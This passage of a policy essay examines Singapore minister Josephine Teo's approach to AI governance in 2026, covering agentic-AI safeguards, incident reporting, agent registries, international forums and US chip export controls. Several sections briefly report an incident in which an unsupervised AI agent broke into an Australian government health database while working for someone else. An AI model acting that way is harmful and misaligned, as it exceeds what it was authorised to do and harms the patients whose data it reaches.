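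### October 2026 and after

The Australian government disclosed that breach on 23 September, and at least three Singapore MPs filed questions about it. Teo answered in writing on 6 October. She said that no Singapore agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent, and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). CNA's headline was about the government's study of these safeguards.

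The change was smaller than the headline suggests. Teo had promised stronger safeguards in March, and "continuing" implies that the work had already begun. But her example in March was frontier models, which foreign companies build, while in October she spoke of high-risk uses. Rules about those would apply mainly to organisations that deploy AI in Singapore. She did not say which uses she meant, and Singapore law has no general definition of a high-risk use.

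Tan Kiat How took follow-up questions in Parliament the next day. He again described the risks of agents as extensions of existing challenges, and said the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its frameworks. The journalist Tan (2026) quotes his statement about the review at length in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, and it is almost word for word the one Low had received a year earlier. In the meantime, the government had published and revised the agentic framework but had announced no result of the review that would bind organisations deploying agents. By then, MAS had issued its AI risk guidelines and planned to ask financial firms in 2027 what further guidance they needed on agents.

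Alex Yam of the PAP asked whether AI developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of such incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but did not tell the authorities there until weeks later. Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" developers who take responsibility, but that the country could not wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He did not cite any duty on developers to notify the authorities, but said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules.

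A week later, Senior Minister K. Shanmugam said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies for full and immediate transparency about incidents (Chee, 2026, *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*). Because this was a request, a company could respond slowly or not at all.

On 4 November the PAP's Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in which a bank or shop could check an agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at the ministry, supported the aim. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government will first work with industry and then assess whether it needs a registry. MAS is already developing a system with financial institutions and AI firms to verify an agent's authority before a transaction goes through, and the government's technology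 agency is building an internal register of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them. If these smaller projects work, they would give the government some experience on which to base a wider requirement.

### Whether to wait

The case for waiting is strongest where existing law already deals with the harm. Tan Kiat How told Parliament about an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. The Personal Data Protection Act covers a leak like this whether the employee wrote the script, copied it from a website or got it from a chatbot, so an AI law would add little except a second set of obligations.

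Premature technical rules could also do harm. If Parliament had required companies in 2023 to test only what their chatbots wrote, those tests would have missed the errors an agent can make before reaching a good final answer. Teo wrote in October that observing and testing powerful models provides the "essential evidence" for deciding what limits to set, as Chee reported. Complying with rules also costs money, and a small shop with a customer-service chatbot could hardly afford a bank's compliance department. In March, Teo told Parliament that only 15% of small and medium-sized companies used AI, and she wants to help 10,000 local enterprises adopt it over three years.

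These are good arguments against a detailed general law, but they do not explain why the ministry has named no trigger for enforceable standards. It could say, for example, that it would propose binding rules for a sector after a serious incident there, or if a survey found that most organisations were ignoring the framework. Lim and Yeo could then check whether the condition had been met. Without such a commitment, the ministry can keep answering "still developing" for as long as AI keeps changing. Waiting also has a drawback, even when it produces better rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that governments at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, people depend on it and it is hard to change.

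The incentives to follow voluntary guidance are also uneven. A company less visible than a bank may save money by letting its agent act without human approval, while its more careful competitors bear that cost. The incentive is weakest when the victim is not a customer, as with the patients whose health database an agent entered while working for somebody else. The ministry's test depends on whether existing measures are effective, yet none of its replies to Low, Lim, Yeo, Cai or Lee includes a figure for how many organisations follow the framework. Without that figure, it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether voluntary guidance is effective.

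A few narrow duties would avoid most of the problems with a general law. Parliament could require human approval for a short list of irreversible actions, such as very large payments, much as it banned one kind of election deepfake. It could also require AI developers to report promptly when their agents break into someone's systems, as Yam's question implied. This duty would be harder to enforce against a developer with no presence in Singapore, but the largest developers do business there and have reason to stay on good terms with its government.

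## What she says a small state needs from international AI governance

Laws on how organisations in Singapore use AI cannot determine how companies in California or China build it. Teo starts from this limit when she argues for international governance, usually as the representative of a small state.

Singapore has about 6 million people and a workforce of 3.5 million. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s virtual interview* (2023), Teo told a European audience that AI appealed to such a small country as a "force multiplier" that would let the same number of workers do more. But the most capable models come from abroad, and so do many of the risks. A few weeks later, in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference* (2023), she described AI as a technology "that no country can stop from entering its borders".

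In April 2025, a week before Singapore's general election, Teo told AI researchers that voters choose their government but live with AI "without much say over who shapes its trajectory". The government of a small country is in a similar position, though she prefers to stress what it can still choose to do, such as preparing its people and contributing to research.

Much of this is also true of large countries. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, relies on foreign models too. But small states have less market power. The European Union can threaten an AI company with the loss of hundreds of millions of customers, whereas a company could leave Singapore without losing much revenue.

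### Compatible rules, shared tests and open forums

In 2023 Teo said AI needed "common rules, standards and benchmarks". She usually asks for something a little weaker, which is rules that differ between countries but work together. In *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit* (2026), she pointed out that an agreement to allow flights is useless if the aircraft's door doesn't fit the airport's boarding bridge. The ten other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, have different data laws from Singapore's, but they have agreed on standard contract clauses that let companies exchange data. ASEAN also has a voluntary guide to AI governance.

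Compatibility is especially valuable to a small market. A developer may not build a special version of its product for 6 million people, but it might do so for all of Southeast Asia. But voluntary frameworks are much easier to match than binding laws. A Singapore company that sells AI in Europe still has to obey the EU's AI Act, even if Singapore's official guidance closely matches it.

Her second request is shared testing. At a UN session in February 2026, she said that countries already largely agree on principles such as fairness and transparency, and that the challenge is to apply them (Teo, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). She wanted evaluation methods that work under different countries' rules, and training so that countries without large research communities can understand the results. Sharing the work saves money, and anyone can test an openly released model, but testing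 an unreleased one requires the developer's permission.

Her third request is for a place in the discussion. "It cannot be a few speaking for all of us," she said in 2023. In 2024, the UN found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, and that only seven, all developed countries, belonged to every one (Global Issues, *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance*, 2025).

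### From Bletchley to Geneva

Singapore itself has usually been invited to international talks on AI. Teo attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and then prime minister Lee Hsien Loong took part online (MFA, *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Singapore endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States and China, and agreed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute on testing. When Teo described the summit to the European audience two weeks later, she also asked for smaller and developing countries to have a voice.

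Others represented Singapore at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined online, and Janil Puthucheary, then a senior minister of state at Teo's ministry, went in person, according to MFA's *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024).

On 6 November 2024 Teo signed a memorandum on AI safety in London with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas of work for the two countries' safety institutes: research, international standards, sharing information and developing tests. Teo said she especially valued their joint support for the international network of such institutes.

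Britain was a useful partner because leading developers had let its institute test some models before release. MDDI's announcement promises that the institutes will exchange knowledge but does not mention access to models. Eighteen months later, the Singapore government still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Singapore has since approached Anthropic directly. In October 2026 the company signed a memorandum with the government on technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

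In an interview at a Financial Times conference on the day she signed the British agreement, Teo was asked whether AI needed a global discussion. She said "absolutely", but added that such discussions "take a lot longer", so Singapore had to act when it could (*Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit*, 2024). She hoped other countries could use Singapore's measures, such as its new ban on election deepfakes, as a reference.

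The April 2025 research meeting in Singapore was another way to act early. A country without a leading AI company can still host researchers from those companies, and the resulting Singapore Consensus gave Singapore's government a part in setting research priorities. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries came to a second meeting in May 2026, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The updated Consensus gave more attention to AI agents, openly released models and how societies can withstand AI's effects.

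The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. It was open to all 193 member states, which made it closer to the forum Teo had asked for. Teo welcomed it in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025) and called closing the digital divide an "urgent need". Singapore contributed the Singapore Digital Gateway, a new collection of its policy frameworks, guides and software for other governments to use.

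She spoke at several sessions of the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026. At the UN session, she said AI governance was becoming more fragmented and the UN's particular value was its "legitimacy and inclusiveness". She welcomed its new scientific panel on AI. On a panel about safety, she was more concerned with keeping her Southeast Asian colleagues interested. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), she advised starting with "near and present dangers", such as harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because ministers may lose interest if the discussion seems too theoretical.

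This is probably good advice for keeping a meeting going. But harmful images are one of the problems a country can do most about alone. Teo told the same panel that Singapore had already passed a law requiring online services to remove them after being notified. No small state could deal alone with a foreign company losing control of its AI, so an international forum has more reason to spend time on that risk, even if fewer voters complain about it.

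At the Global Dialogue's meeting in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Teo presented three lessons from Singapore: countries need infrastructure, data and skills; they need to build trust; and AI can do a lot of good. She compared the work to gardening and hoped the forum could become a "community of AI gardeners" (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, 2026). Every country she wanted to include was entitled to attend. She mentioned Singapore's work with two international standards bodies on methods for testing generative AI, but did not propose any new obligation for governments or developers.

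### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore has convened the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN, for more than 30 years. The forum has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. Its digital branch is the main audience for the AI Playbook for Small States, a guide for governments that want to develop AI policies with limited resources.

IMDA wrote the playbook with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation and consulted other members of the forum. According to Thian in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, it collects examples of how small states have put their AI strategies and policies into practice. A government planning its first AI strategy can see what similar countries tried. In *Minister Josephine Teo's Remarks at TBI panel on Global Leadership* (2025), Teo explained the reason for the playbook, saying that Singapore will make mistakes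 and "not everybody has to go through them".

Working with Rwanda was sensible, because small states differ widely. Singapore is rich, has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in Asia and has set aside S$1 billion for a national AI research plan. Many members of the forum could not afford to spend nearly as much, and they may need cheap computing power and reliable electricity before they need a testing toolkit. Teo's arguments about cross-border risks and exclusion from negotiations apply to almost all of them, but her advice on how to respond is easier for Singapore to follow.

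### Choosing between American and Chinese technology

Teo has tried to keep good relations with both the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. She told the Financial Times conference that Singapore discussed AI safety with the United States and was interested in how China regulates content that affects social harmony. In July 2025 she said she hoped relations between the two would improve, but admitted that Singapore's wishes could not make this happen. Fortune (2025) reports that she named AI governance as an area of cooperation with the United States and said Singapore could learn from Chinese industry how to apply AI.

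In India, the moderator of another session asked her how a small state copes as the two countries' technologies split apart. She answered that Singapore has to remain a "trusted node", meaning that other countries can share their most sophisticated technology with it because they trust it to prevent misuse (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, 2026). She said Singapore would be "consistent in being pro-Singapore", so its choices would sometimes match one country's and sometimes another's. Her example was 5G, where mobile operators follow Singapore's rules but choose their own equipment based on performance, security and resilience.

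In Jakarta in June 2026, she applied the same thinking to AI sovereignty. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit* (2026), she accepted that every country must be able to use AI "on its own terms". But she said owning the chips, models, data and applications was unrealistic for most countries, which also have to pay for things like healthcare and education. She proposed instead that a country should be able to use and govern AI for the public good, choose its suppliers and partners freely, and build up its own researchers, developers and investors.

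On the panel afterwards, she said that choosing freely meant asking whether a product performs well, what it costs, and whether it is secure and resilient. In her view, the product's overall value should matter more than whether it comes from "country A or country B", and buyers should also know what they would do if the supplier disappeared.

This definition of sovereignty suits Singapore better than one that requires building everything at home, which would be very expensive and probably produce worse AI. But it describes the buyer's freedom, and the seller's government may care very much about where the buyer's other technology and customers come from. A data centre operator that rents computing power to Chinese companies could find it harder to buy American chips. Even if Singapore is indifferent between country A and country B, buying from one can affect what the other will sell it.

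### When another country controls the supply

Teo's ministry had to address this problem within weeks of the Jakarta speech. After the United States barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Kenneth Tiong, a Workers' Party MP, asked how Singapore would secure access to frontier AI and how far behind it could acceptably fall. MDDI (2026) answered on 7 July, the day Teo spoke in Geneva. It said that export controls and geopolitics would keep affecting access, and that Singapore should "be realistic" and make the most of the models it could still get. It added that Singapore would use several providers.

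MDDI reasonably argued that most users do not need the best models. A shop's chatbot can work well on last year's technology. But the ministry named cybersecurity as one of the uses for which frontier access does help, and a delay there is more serious because an attacker may have the better model. Having several providers protects Singapore if one of them fails or raises its prices, but less so if they are all American and Washington restricts them together. MDDI did not say how large a lag would be acceptable.

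The next restriction came on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It said these countries posed a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted. The US government wanted to stop China from obtaining the chips through third countries or renting them in foreign data centres. The rule followed accusations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, had helped send Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

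Teo was in San Francisco that day for a conference held by the news company Semafor. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) presented her remarks as an assurance that legitimate businesses would keep "trusted access". Her own words, quoted in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), were more cautious. She asked "how we can facilitate trusted access to this very important AI infrastructure". She was promising to negotiate, and Singapore could hardly promise more because American officials will decide on the licences.

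She also said that Singapore does not condone anyone using their association with it to break other countries' laws, and that companies that also break Singapore's laws will face investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong offered the next day to help the United States check how companies use the chips (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). American officials had already inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025.

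Most of the chips that Nvidia records as sales to Singapore never go there. Tham cites figures from 2025 showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of the company's revenue from chip sales, but that only about 1% of the chips were used in the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on the chips used elsewhere and was more concerned about the small share that local companies and data centres use. That share should be fairly easy to inspect. On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

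Being a trusted node therefore gives Singapore something to bargain with. It hosts about 6,000 American companies and can offer inspections and a record of cooperation. None of this kept it off the list of five countries. The freedom Teo described in Jakarta is the freedom to choose among available products, and other governments can narrow that selection without asking her.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

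In September 2026 Singapore began to ask for stronger international rules. During the UN General Assembly, it signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding international oversight of frontier AI models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. Early reports attributed the call to Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries. By late October, AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) counted 21 other countries and the European Commission.

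The declaration goes well beyond the voluntary guidance Singapore relies on at home. The two positions are compatible, since Singapore's law has limited reach over foreign developers and an international agreement could cover them. They are also convenient for Singapore, because binding rules would fall mainly on companies in other countries and companies deploying AI in Singapore would keep most of their freedom.

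Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, separately told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries "must explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought AI might also need an international institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications. He said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

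A framework convention sets out principles, creates institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements. That makes it easier to join, but progress can be slow. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets under it took effect only in 2005, without the United States. An AI convention could have the same trouble, because the United States and China are home to most of the companies it would need to cover.

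Wong made a smaller proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. He suggested a pilot in which countries would share reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to exchange, then learn what works before considering a wider system. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that participation would be voluntary and that the hosts set no timetable for the follow-up expert talks.

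The pilot suits a small state. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that users also see the models fail. Singapore has many users, so it would have information to contribute. The system would still miss a lot without the developers' reports. For example, governments sharing information could not have warned anyone about the breach of the Australian health database until OpenAI disclosed it.

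These proposals came from the foreign minister, the prime minister and a group of governments. At the Semafor event in November, Teo said of the work with Norway and Finland that nobody knew what a system of shared responsibility for AI would eventually look like, but it had to start somewhere. Ng reported her saying that if "a coalition of the willing" could agree on something, such as how to report safety incidents, they should "take it as far as possible".

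Her comment fits Wong's pilot better than a UN convention, which would need many more governments to agree. It also departs from her 2023 objection to a few speaking for everyone, since the declaration's signatories are a small minority of UN members. Starting with a small group is justified if others can join and change what it designs. If the group settles the categories and procedures before inviting everyone else, most of the Forum of Small States will again have to accept rules that others wrote.
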